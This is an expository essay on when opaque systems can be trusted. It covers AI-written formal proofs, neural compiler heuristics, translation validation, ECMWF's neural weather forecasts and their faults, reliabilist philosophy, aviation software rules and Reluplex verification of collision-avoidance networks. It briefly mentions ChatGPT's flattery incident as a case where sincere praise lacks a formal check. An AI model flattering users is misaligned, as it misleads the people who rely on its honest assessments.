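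The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no English version to compare it with, and people are still trying to write one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a 265-page guide, written with AI models from three companies, that reduces the argument to thirteen statements but doesn't prove any of them outright. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a much shorter Lean version of about 76,000 lines, and all six checkers that Rubinstein ran accepted it.

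*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same result, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Mathematicians could read Masullo's draft, but the only proof they could rely on was the one Alpöge had announced, which they could not read.

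### A neural network inside LLVM

People can use an opaque tool safely by checking its output afterwards, or by letting it choose only among options that are all correct. Google's engineers took the second approach when they put a neural network inside LLVM, as Trofin, Qian and colleagues described in *MLGO* (2021).

The network makes decisions about inlining, which means replacing a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Using the `add` function from the first section, a compiler could turn the first of these lines into the second:

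```
int twice(int a, int b) { return 2 * add(a, b); }
int twice(int a, int b) { return 2 * (a + b); }
```

Both versions return the same number. Inlining saves the instructions for making the call and often allows further simplifications, but if a long function is called from fifty places, fifty copies will make the program much bigger. Each decision also affects later ones. LLVM's handwritten rule estimates how much code a copy would add and compares the estimate with a threshold.

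Google's engineers replaced this rule with a small network. For each call, it receives eleven numbers, such as the size of the two functions and how many places call them, and outputs yes or no. The engineers trained it by compiling a large amount of code and rewarding decisions that made the result smaller. With the network, LLVM produced programs up to 7 percent smaller than with its strongest setting for reducing size. The network also worked well on software outside its training data and on the original software after months of changes. In 2022 Google reported that a second network, which decides which values to keep in registers, let large data-centre programs handle 0.3 to 1.5 percent more requests per second.

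LLVM includes the code for using these networks, but Clang normally uses the handwritten rules. Anyone who wants a network has to build the compiler with one. Google has used the inlining network for its Fuchsia operating system and for Chrome on Android phones.

Nobody needs to know why the network selected a particular call. A bad choice will make the program bigger or slower, but the program should still do what the source code means, because ordinary LLVM code does the copying. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested had the harder job of writing the assembly language themselves, and they could write anything, including wrong programs.

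The network's choices could produce an unusual pattern of inlining that exposes a bug in a later step of the compiler, or changes the behaviour of a program that does something undefined. Every change to a handwritten rule carries the same risks.

### Checking each compilation

Giving a tool only safe options works for inlining because people already know how to copy a function correctly. For other optimisations, a separate program can compare the code before and after and try to prove that the two versions mean the same. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed this in 1998 and called it translation validation. A validator's proof covers a single compilation, whereas CompCert's proof covers every program the compiler will accept. Proving a single compilation correct is usually easier and requires no knowledge of how the optimiser works, so the optimiser could even give a different output every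 time.

A validator would have caught the mistake in the function `g`, where an old version of LLVM shortened "x is 0 or less than −3" to "x is less than −3". It would use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to look for any x on which the two tests give different results. The solver would find 0, and the validator would reject the change. For `f`, which LLVM could safely shorten, the solver would prove that no such x exists.

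Lopes, Lee and colleagues built a validator of this kind for LLVM and described it in *Alive2* (2021). When they ran it on LLVM's own tests, they found 47 new bugs. Alive2 follows loops for only a limited number of rounds, so it can miss errors that appear only after those rounds. No validator can settle every case, because no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing.

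A validator can check a language model's work too. In *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024), Taneja and colleagues had a model rewrite loops so that the processor handles several numbers at once, then gave the results to Alive2, which proved 38.2 percent of the rewritten loops correct. The others weren't necessarily wrong, but a cautious programmer could use the proved ones and keep the original code for the rest without understanding the model.

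### Where checking runs out

All these methods need a precise statement of what counts as correct. In Lean this is the theorem, and for a validator it is the original program. The shop owner who asked an agent to remove duplicate customers gave no such statement. A checker could prove that a program keeps one row per email address, but not that the owner wanted this. OpenAI's engineers had a similar problem with ChatGPT's flattery, because sincere praise has no formal definition.

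Checking must also take less work than producing the answer, or people might as well do the work themselves. It often takes far less. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that they are 89 and 97. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and con-leche checked the result in minutes. Some claims have no such quick check, though. A validator can show that a compiled program is correct, but showing that it is the smallest correct program would generally mean ruling out every smaller one. Google's engineers measure the size of the resulting program and don't try to prove that their network's inlining decisions are the best possible.

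Writing formal proofs used to take so much work that few people could use this approach. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, led by Hales, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The same reduction in labor could let agents prove that their programs are correct, which would be better evidence than the tests that Martin relies on.

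### Agents that write software with proofs

Bursuc and colleagues tested this in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) by giving models thousands of formal specifications and asking for programs, each with a machine-checked proof that it met its specification. The models succeeded on 27 percent of the tasks in Lean, 44 percent in Verus (a tool for checking Rust programs), and 82 percent in Dafny (a language in which a solver fills in much of the proof automatically). The tasks differed between languages, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Models from 2026 would probably do much better, given what they have proved in mathematics.

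con-leche, the checker that went through the Riemann proof in three minutes, is an example from 2026 of larger software that an AI both wrote and proved correct. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts how it came about. After the bugs of July, he wanted a checker that could be relied on absolutely. He first had Claude build one that justified each step it took in a simpler logical system, much as a validator justifies each compilation. After a few weeks he gave this up because all the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. Claude then wrote con-leche, which does no such bookkeeping while it runs, because Claude proved in advance that it can never accept a proof of something false.

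Breitner, an expert on Lean, supervised the work closely, so con-leche doesn't show that agents could do this alone or how often they would succeed. It does show that the result needn't be slow. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel.

The proof of con-leche assumes that its set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. De Moura is more concerned about the unverified compiler that turns con-leche into machine code. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and a verification tool to prove that the Rust version, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Anyone who runs both versions is relying on two different compilers,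 and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug.

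## Weather forecasts from equations and from neural networks

Nobody can prove a weather forecast correct in advance, but anyone can check it once the day has passed. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, produces them with two systems. The older one, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), calculates the weather from the laws of physics. The newer one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), is a neural network that learned from past weather and has been in daily operation since February 2025. Users of the forecasts can't follow how either system produces them.

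### How each system makes a forecast

Both systems start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which forecasters call the analysis. Instruments don't cover the whole atmosphere, so ECMWF combines readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short-range forecast made a few hours earlier (*From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

IFS divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how each one will change over the next few minutes. Its grid spacing is 9 km, according to ECMWF's launch text for AIFS (reposted by the GeoGarage blog, 2025). Suppose one cell is at 14 degrees, its western neighbour is at 10, and the wind blows from the west at 10 metres per second. In 450 seconds the air moves 4.5 km, or half a cell. Half the cell now contains air at 10 degrees and half at 14, so its new temperature is 12. The real program uses a more accurate method and also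 accounts for pressure, moisture, sunlight and many other factors. After updating every cell, it repeats the calculation from the new values.

A grid this fine has about six million columns of air, each with more than a hundred layers. At 450 seconds per step, a 15-day forecast takes 2,880 steps, or more than a trillion cell updates. A person could check any one of these updates but could not follow all of them.

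The physics is also incomplete. Many clouds are much smaller than a 9 km cell, so programmers add formulas that estimate their average effect, and these formulas affect one another. Climate models work in much the same way, and the philosopher Eric Winsberg, whom Doboszewski and Elder quote, says that even their developers don't always understand which features account for the models' successes.

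AIFS takes in the recent state of the atmosphere and outputs the state six hours later, then uses that output as the input for the next six hours, much as a language model adds one token at a time. Nobody gave it a rule about wind carrying cold air. It learned mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining old observations with a version of its physics model. ECMWF says it trained the second version of one AIFS model for 300,000 steps on the weather of 1979 to 2022, then for 7,900 more on its own recent analyses. Because nothing forces the outputs to be physically consistent with each other, AIFS has occasionally forecast rain without any cloud, according to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*.

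Small errors in the analysis grow, as in the chaotic map of the first section. ECMWF therefore runs each system about fifty times from slightly different starting points to get a range of possible outcomes, called an ensemble. AIFS Single makes one forecast at a time, and AIFS ENS, which ECMWF launched in July 2025, makes an ensemble.

### Scores and costs

Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, compare the two systems:

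| What the system forecasts | AIFS compared with IFS |
|---|---|
| Most conditions at the surface and higher up, several days ahead | errors typically 5–15% smaller |
| Rain and snow | about 10% better |
| Positions of tropical cyclones | substantially smaller errors |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | generally larger errors, because AIFS makes the storms too weak |

AIFS improves on IFS by half a day to a day for rain and snow, so its five-day forecast of them is about as good as an IFS forecast for four or four and a half days ahead. AIFS does worse than IFS high in the atmosphere. ECMWF found that the AIFS ensemble predicted temperature at roughly 16 km less accurately than the physics ensemble.

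In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded both systems on the same day. ECMWF (2026) reports that the new AIFS Single forecasts snow cover better than the new IFS, and ocean waves substantially better.

Neural forecasts also take much less computing power to run. A physics model needs a supercomputer, but *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models can produce a forecast in minutes on a single GPU. *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Remete, 2026) describes an ECMWF pilot that runs AI forecasts on machines like desktop computers. These comparisons leave out the computing needed for training and for the analysis, and ECMWF still uses its physics model to make the analysis for AIFS. It is also testing neural forecasts that start directly from observations.

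### Why forecasters accepted AIFS quickly

In October 2025, eight months after AIFS Single went into operation, an advisory committee of ECMWF's member states reviewed it. Haiden and Chevallier report that the committee found machine-learning forecasts better than the physics model's on many measures. It also found them less "jumpy", meaning that successive forecasts for the same day changed less. Of the neural networks in this report, AIFS Single was the quickest to win over its expert users through its record.

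One reason is that forecasters soon see what the weather actually did. AIFS makes a new forecast every six hours, so by the time of the review it had made more than 900, and forecasters had seen the outcomes of nearly all of them. Before the launch, ECMWF could also test AIFS on past weather that wasn't in its training data. Forecasters can check a doubtful forecast by waiting, whereas a programmer who suspects a compiler bug has to work out from the C standard what the program should have done.

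ECMWF also publishes scorecards comparing AIFS with IFS, and a list of known faults for each. Meteorologists were publishing such comparisons long before neural forecasts. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell, 2026) describes how researchers have used a shared archive to compare weather centres' ensembles for twenty years.

IFS still runs alongside AIFS, so a forecaster who doubts one system can look at the other. ECMWF's *Newsletter no 187* (2026) says the aim is "not to replace physically based modelling" but to combine the strengths of both.

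### Weather that breaks records

A model could score well on average and still forecast the most dangerous weather poorly, because extreme days are rare. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues examined forecasts for times and places where the weather had broken local records in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026). In 2020 alone there were 162,751 cases of record heat, counting each grid cell and time separately. Three leading AI models usually beat ECMWF's physics model on ordinary days, but the physics model was more accurate on records for heat, cold and wind.

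The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew as the weather exceeded the old record by more. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks interpolate between weather patterns in their training data, whereas a physics model's equations still apply when the temperature passes an old record.

In October two groups disputed this conclusion. The AI models in the study each produced a single forecast and had been trained to minimize squared error. The best forecast by that standard is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 43 degrees, and the record is 40. Even a perfect forecaster of averages would predict 39, despite the one-in-three chance of a record. If the temperature then reached 43, the forecast would be 4 degrees too low. A single run of a physics model, by contrast,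 shows one possible course of the weather, so it sometimes reaches 43.

Zhang and colleagues anticipated a related objection, that selecting days that turned out extreme favours models that predict extremes too often. So they also looked at cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and the physics model still did better. But this doesn't solve the problem with averages. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compared how much information single forecasts contain about extremes, instead of using the forecast values directly, and the AI models did better on record-breaking events.

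Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles. They tested two of Google's AI models against ECMWF's physics ensemble on the weather of 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than anything in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the better AI model. With weather stations as the reference, the gap was smaller, at 62 to 63 percent for the physics ensemble and 50 to 52 percent for the two AI models. Weather services usually correct a physics model's output statistically before using it. A standard correction cut the share of records above the physics ensemble's range to 9 to 16 percent, about the same as for the AI models, but made the ensemble predict records too often.

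The other group, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), found in *Beyond the record* that four AI ensembles mostly beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records, while results for wind were mixed. The advantage on heat grew as temperatures went further beyond the record, but the most extreme category contained only 28 cases. For one AI model, about 99 percent of the improvement in two-day heat forecasts came from cases without a record. That model gave fewer false alarms but was no better at predicting the records that did occur.

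Both groups also found that the ranking can depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues compared two of ECMWF's reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contained 622,799 cases of record heat and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. Whether a forecast was right depends on the actual weather, but between weather stations, people know that weather only through reconstructions.

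None of these studies tested AIFS. AIFS Single was trained to minimise squared error, so anyone who relies on it alone should take the warning from Zhang and colleagues seriously. ECMWF reports that AIFS Single's forecasts are too smooth and underestimate the strongest winds around cyclones. The October results give some reason to expect AIFS ENS to do better, at least for heat.

### Is a good record enough?

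The philosopher Juan Durán thinks that people can be justified in believing a computer's output without knowing how the computer produced it. He and Nico Formanek defended this view, called computational reliabilism, for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán extends it to machine learning in *Beyond Transparency* (2026). By his working definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it was produced by a reliable system, meaning one that gives true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time.

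Durán sorts the "reliability indicators" that people use to judge whether a system is reliable into three types: the technical performance of the algorithm, the scientific practice around it, and the social process through which a community comes to consider it reliable. AIFS seems to have all three. ECMWF publishes AIFS's error scores, meteorologists routinely compare its forecasts with observations, and the member states' experts review it.

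Durán doesn't think high accuracy is enough to show that a network is reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network to tell from ID photographs whether people were criminals, and reported about 95 percent accuracy. To rule out memorisation, they retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 percent. Durán still counts the network as unreliable. He points out that people can produce high accuracy by choosing the data and settings carefully, and that Ptolemy's model of the planets predicted their positions well although it described their motions incorrectly.

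This makes computational reliabilism more demanding than the first section's simple appeal to a good record. It also makes the view harder to separate from its rivals, since the best reason to distrust the criminal classifier comes from what people know about faces and crime. But that is knowledge about the subject, not about the network's weights, and meteorologists have a great deal of similar knowledge about the weather.

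Creel, who distinguished the three forms of transparency, thinks that a record of success matters but that scientists should keep trying to see inside their systems, partly because transparency helps them find artifacts, which are results caused by a fault in the system and not by the thing they are studying. In Creel's example, scientists had two standard cosmology programs, CLASS and CAMB, calculate the same quantity and found coding errors that cosmologists hadn't known about. The comparison revealed the errors without anyone reading the code, but the scientists had to study numerical details of the programs to make them agree.

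### Rain from a clear sky

In 2025, AIFS Single forecast rain day after day at certain points on its grid, including one in the Fens in eastern England and one in southern Mongolia, even under cloudless high pressure. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm, according to ECMWF's list of faults. ECMWF called the fault "rain pox" in slides from 2026.

Rain makes soil wet, so the two go together in the training data, and AIFS had learned to predict rain from wet soil in a way that made no physical sense. According to the slides, the fault appeared after an update to IFS changed the soil moisture in the analysis. The physics model had a soil-moisture fault too, which ECMWF fixed in an emergency change on 14 May 2025. ECMWF later apologised for not telling users sooner (ECMWF, 2025).

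ECMWF repaired AIFS by retraining it with soil moisture given a hundredth of its previous weight. The new model, which went into operation on 31 July, was as skilful as the old one but did not forecast false rain (ECMWF, 2025). Unlike OpenAI after the flattery incident, ECMWF could remove the fault without giving up the model's other improvements.

Creel is right that a score can conceal this kind of error. The faulty and repaired models scored about equally well, because a few bad points make little difference to an average over more than half a million. But anyone who knows some meteorology can see that rain from a clear sky is wrong, so nobody needed to look inside the network to notice the fault. A score for dry days at each grid point would also have shown it. Understanding the network mattered more for the repair, because ECMWF needed an idea of what the network had learned before it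 knew which training setting to change. It tested that idea by retraining, without tracing any individual weights.

Fast feedback doesn't reveal every fault quickly. The false rain stayed in the forecasts for months, and ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists unphysical patterns, still under investigation, that can appear beneath mountains such as the Andes more than ten days into a forecast.

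### When the physics model changed

Another objection to computational reliabilism is that a good record may not carry over to new conditions. Record-breaking weather is one test of this, and ECMWF's upgrade of IFS in May 2026 was another. The upgrade improved how IFS represents snow on sea ice, among other things, and this changed the analysis that AIFS takes as its input. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, report that the existing versions of AIFS did worse with the new analysis.

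The team added the five months of trial data it had from the new physics model to the last stage of AIFS's training. This helped, but when forecasts were checked against the analysis, the new AIFS Single still made errors up to 30 percent larger for Arctic surface temperatures than its predecessor had made with the old analysis. When forecasts were checked against observations, AIFS ENS generally still predicted these temperatures better than the upgraded physics model.

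A supporter of Durán could fairly say that the indicators worked, since ECMWF found the problem before the upgrade and reduced it. But ECMWF knew when to look because it was making the change itself. If a sensor or the climate drifts slowly, forecasters get no notice that the old record no longer applies.

### Independent checks

Doboszewski and Elder reach a view close to Durán's from a harder case, the imaging of black holes, where nobody can go and see whether a picture is right. They set four conditions for relying on an opaque method:

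- Its training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Its users should keep track of biases that their own choices may introduce.
- They should test it on things that people have already studied by other means.
- Where they use it on something new, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

To illustrate the first condition, they describe a network trained on simulated galaxies to estimate how much matter a simulated universe contains. It was accurate to within about 10 percent on galaxies from the simulation it was trained on, but failed on galaxies from a different simulation. AIFS had a milder form of this problem when its analysis changed.

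Doboszewski and Elder also describe a search for asteroid trails in pictures from the Hubble telescope. Volunteers marked 1,488 trails, a network trained on these found 2,487 more candidates, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Experts could check the candidates by looking at the pictures, so nobody had to know how the network recognised a trail. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that there is little need to make a network explainable where such checks exist.

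AIFS meets the third condition every day. It is less clear that it meets the fourth, because it was trained on data that the physics model helped produce and starts each forecast from that model's analysis. If both systems predict the same storm, they may share a mistake, much as two compilers might if one were based on the other's code. Weather station readings are a better check, though the analysis uses them too.

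Doboszewski and Elder are most troubled by opacity in simulations that people wrote from known physics. Astronomers simulate the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and compare the results with eleven facts from observation. No simulation matches all eleven. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran it for longer. Although the astronomers know every equation in the program, they can't tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the numerical method is at fault.

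This argument is a reason not to trust IFS more than AIFS simply because people wrote its equations. Knowing the equations helps when developers can trace a failure to one of them, but in a large simulation they often can't. The argument doesn't show that physics models are generally more opaque than neural networks. Doboszewski and Elder say that simulations of another black hole, M87*, do reproduce what astronomers observe, so the problem is specific to this case.

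### When the answer comes decades later

Forecasts that reach further ahead take longer to check. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes the experimental neural forecasts for up to six weeks ahead that ECMWF announced on 4 December 2026. A year contains 36 separate ten-day periods but only eight separate six-week periods, so it takes much longer to learn whether a six-week system is reliable.

Someone deciding in 2026 how high to build a sea wall can't first check a climate projection for 2080. Even in 2080 the check may be inconclusive, because the projection assumes a certain amount of greenhouse gas emissions and people may emit a different amount. Scientists can test a climate model on the past century, but its developers already knew that century's temperatures when they adjusted the model.

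A climate projection has one advantage over a weather forecast, because it concerns averages over many years, which can be predictable when single days are not, like the average of a thousand throws of a die. Energy is also conserved in a warmer world, which is a good reason to prefer a model with that law built in over a network trained only on weather since 1979. But clouds affect how much the planet warms, and the formulas for them are approximations tested mainly in the present climate.

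Users of weather forecasts soon find out whether a forecast was right, so they can largely do without knowing why the model gave it. Users of climate projections can't check them so soon, which makes Creel's case for transparency much stronger there. Creel reports that the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Winsberg think it is impossible to tell how much each part of some complex climate models contributes to the model's successes and failures. Creel responds by looking for partial transparency, asking which kind of knowledge a particular task requires.

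## Aircraft software: rules for compilers and for neural networks

Forecasters can wait a day to check whether a model was right, but faults in an airliner's flight controls need to be found before it flies, so aviation authorities ask for evidence in advance. They have had rules about compilers for more than thirty years and are now writing rules for neural networks.

### What the rules ask of a compiler

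The main document is DO-178C, which the standards organisations RTCA and EUROCAE published in 2011. It sorts aircraft software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Level A, the strictest, is for software whose failure could cause a crash.

Developers of Level A software can either qualify the compiler, which means showing beforehand that it is reliable enough for them to skip some checks on its output, or leave it unqualified and make all the checks. A companion document, DO-330, defines five grades of qualification. The strictest applies to any tool, such as a compiler, that could put an error into Level A software. The tool's developers must have specified, reviewed and tested it about as thoroughly as Level A software itself. A tool that can only fail to detect an error, such as a program that compares test results, needs a lower grade.

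GCC's developers did not work that way, and even CompCert's proof would meet only part of DO-330's requirements. Most developers of aircraft software therefore leave the compiler unqualified. They derive tests from written requirements and run those tests on the compiled program. Under DO-178C, verifying the program makes the compiler acceptable for that program only. If the developers change the compiler's version or settings, their earlier tests may no longer count.

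Tests can miss parts of a program, so DO-178C also requires developers to trace each requirement to its source code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Developers then measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a warning should sound when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, the tests need one case where both are true, one where it is only low, and one where only the wheels are up. If the tests leave some code unexercised, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

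They can usually measure this on the source code, with an exception at Level A that LDRA's *Object code verification* quotes. If the compiler generates machine instructions that don't trace directly to statements in the source, developers must verify those instructions separately. The rule's own example is a check on the bounds of an array. Here is a line of Ada, a language common in aircraft, that adds the Ith speed in a list of ten to a total, followed by what the compiler may produce:

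```
Total := Total + Speed (I);

if I is less than 1 or more than 10, report an error
otherwise add the Ith speed to Total
```

A single test with I = 3 runs the whole source line but never reaches the error report. The source contains no decision at that point, so measuring coverage on the source wouldn't reveal that the error report is untested.

Morton's *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9* traces this requirement to the 1992 version of the rules and explains that it covers side effects as well as hidden branches. A compiler's supplier can help developers meet it. For its *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study*, AdaCore examined the output of one version of its Ada compiler, following a position paper in which certification authorities accepted that developers could identify the untraceable instructions and verify only those. To automate some of this work, Brauer,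 Dahlweid and Peleska built tools for an Airbus control system. Their paper, *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), reports that the authorities accepted the method for Level A.

Under these rules, people must account for what the compiler added to a particular program, but they don't have to understand the compiler itself. Few programmers who cite compilers as a reason not to read AI-generated code are thinking of this requirement.

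The 1992 aviation rules allowed developers to qualify only deterministic tools. In Order 8110.49, the US Federal Aviation Administration later accepted tools whose output varied, as long as every possible variation was correct. Van Doren makes the same argument about the compiler that picks registers at random. But the agency still did not allow variation in the output of tools that affect the final program loaded into the aircraft, so that compiler could not have qualified.

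An AI agent that writes source code could in principle take the same unqualified route as GCC. Developers using it would need requirements detailed enough that every piece of code could be traced to one. At Level A, someone other than the code's author must also review the code against those requirements. Martin's practice of leaving agents' code unread would not meet the review requirement.

### Where a trained network doesn't fit

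Suppose a developer wants to put a small neural network, with 300 units and 13,000 parameters, into an aircraft. The program that runs it is a short loop of multiplications and additions. The developer can trace that loop to a requirement ("multiply each input by its weight") and translate it with an ordinary compiler. All of DO-178C's steps work for the loop, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the network gives good advice.

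Tracing fails first, because nobody chose the individual weights and no requirement explains why the 4,217th is 0.31 rather than 0.35. Coverage can still be measured, but the result means little. A single run executes every line of the loop. If each unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, it makes one decision, and a modest set of tests could exercise all 300 decisions in both directions. But those decisions have 2³⁰⁰ conceivable combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Ordinary programs also have huge numbers of combinations, but their developers can usually say which parts are independent of one another.

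For many networks, developers cannot write complete requirements. A developer can state exactly when the low-altitude warning should sound, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels in a camera image are runways. A network that has to find the runway must therefore be specified partly by examples.

EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the group writing the new standard, gives a different reason for needing one, describing AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other software in aircraft. This is misleading for the networks that the first version of the standard will cover. With fixed weights and a fixed order of arithmetic, such a network always returns the same output for the same input, but it would still fail the tracing requirement.

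### What regulators propose

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has developed its approach in a series of papers. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a NASA talk by Brat, lists the main parts of the first paper as an analysis of trustworthiness, "learning assurance", explainability and ways to reduce the remaining risk. The current guidance is the 283-page second issue of EASA's concept paper for Level 1 and 2 machine learning. At Level 1, an AI system assists a person, and at Level 2 it works together with one. These levels describe how much the system does, unlike DO-178C's letters, which are based on the harm a failure could do.

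Learning assurance shifts scrutiny from the code to the data and training. In a paper for a 2026 meeting of aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain". For the runway finder, that domain might be daylight landings at paved airports with a minimum visibility. The developer must show that the data represents the domain and is correctly labelled, test how the system copes with disturbances, control which version is in use, and keep monitoring its performance.

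| What DO-178C's method gives ordinary software | What a trained network lacks | What EASA asks for |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement behind every piece of code | A reason for each weight | Controls on collecting, selecting and labelling data |
| Tests that exercise every decision | Decisions that mean something separately | Tests across the declared domain, including robustness tests |
| Code that reviewers can compare with requirements | Readable steps | Explanations of outputs, and measures to limit the remaining risk |

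The replacements in the right-hand column are sensible, but they provide a different kind of assurance. A reviewer who finds a branch with no requirement can question that specific branch. Good data coverage of the domain gives the reviewer a reason to expect good results on average, but there may still be no way to find the rare input on which the network fails badly.

EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published its first proposal for public comment, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU's AI Act that should maintain aviation's current level of safety. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, with or without labels.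 EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the separate rules for different parts of aviation.

Rules of this kind usually depend on an industry standard for the technical detail. A joint committee of SAE International, an American standards organisation, and EUROCAE has been working on one, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. The committee first reviewed where existing standards don't fit machine learning, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The standard has taken longer than planned. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year, but in August the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. In late 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

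According to The Air Current, the first version of the standard will cover only "frozen" models developed through supervised learning. A frozen model's weights don't change once it is in service, and supervised learning trains a model on examples with known answers. Today's leading language models would fall outside the first version even with frozen weights, because their training includes reinforcement learning. EUROCAE expects a study in June 2027 of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

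### The collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu

The best-studied neural networks in aviation are small, trained on known answers, and fixed after training. Engineers developed them for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Large airliners carry an older collision-warning system, TCAS.

The designers of ACAS Xu treated each encounter as a problem of decision-making under uncertainty. They used a computer to solve the problem in advance and stored the results in a table. The system uses seven quantities, including the intruder's distance and direction and both aircraft's speeds, to look up a score for each of five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and weak or strong turns to the left or right. It then selects the advisory with the lowest score.

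The table took up more than two gigabytes, and engineers worried about fitting it into computers certified for aircraft. They tried replacing it with neural networks that approximate its scores. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies a prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each network has 300 units and, according to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022), about 13,000 parameters. Together the networks have roughly 600,000 parameters, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each, about an eight-hundredth of the table's size.

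The table independently specifies what these networks should output, a reference most networks lack, but only at the points it stores. Between those points a network could behave unexpectedly, and Katz and colleagues considered even the 1.5 million simulated encounters of earlier certification work insufficient to rule this out. They wanted proofs that covered every input in a range.

Such proofs are possible because each unit is so simple. Consider a network with one input x and two units. The first unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second does the same with −x. The network adds the two results. Can its output exceed 1 when x is between −1 and 1? Testing a thousand values would leave gaps between them, but four cases cover everything:

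1. If only the first unit is on, x is positive and the output is x, which is at most 1.
2. If only the second is on, x is negative and the output is −x, which is also at most 1.
3. Both units can't be on, because x and −x can't both be positive.
4. If both are off, x is 0 and so is the output.

Within each case, where every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is just a weighted sum, and standard methods can determine whether any input violates the property. With 300 units, there are too many cases to check one by one. The Reluplex program starts without fixing which units are on. It searches for an input that violates the property, letting its candidate solution temporarily break the on-off rule and then repairing the breaches. It splits the problem into cases only when it has repaired the same unit repeatedly. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

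Katz and colleagues tried ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | proved for 41 networks, ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | proved for all 42 networks tried |
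| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | proved for the 1 network tried |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advisory is never a strong turn | ran out of time |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is that or "clear of conflict" | false for the 1 network tried |

The last failure was a real fault: Reluplex produced an input for which the network's output differed from the table's, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For the 35 failures in the second row, the developers decided afterwards that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The decision may well be right, but it shows that people can get a requirement wrong too, and that they need a better reason for changing one than that the network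 failed it.

Nobody had to understand the networks to obtain these results. ARC's researchers could explain only part of a network with 432 parameters, while Reluplex proved properties of networks thirty times larger. Reluplex can also check whether small changes to an input would alter the network's advisory. For one input, it proved that no change of up to 0.1, on the scale the network uses, would do so. For another, it found a change of at most 0.05 that would. There is no comparable guarantee that a language model will respond the same way to a reworded request.

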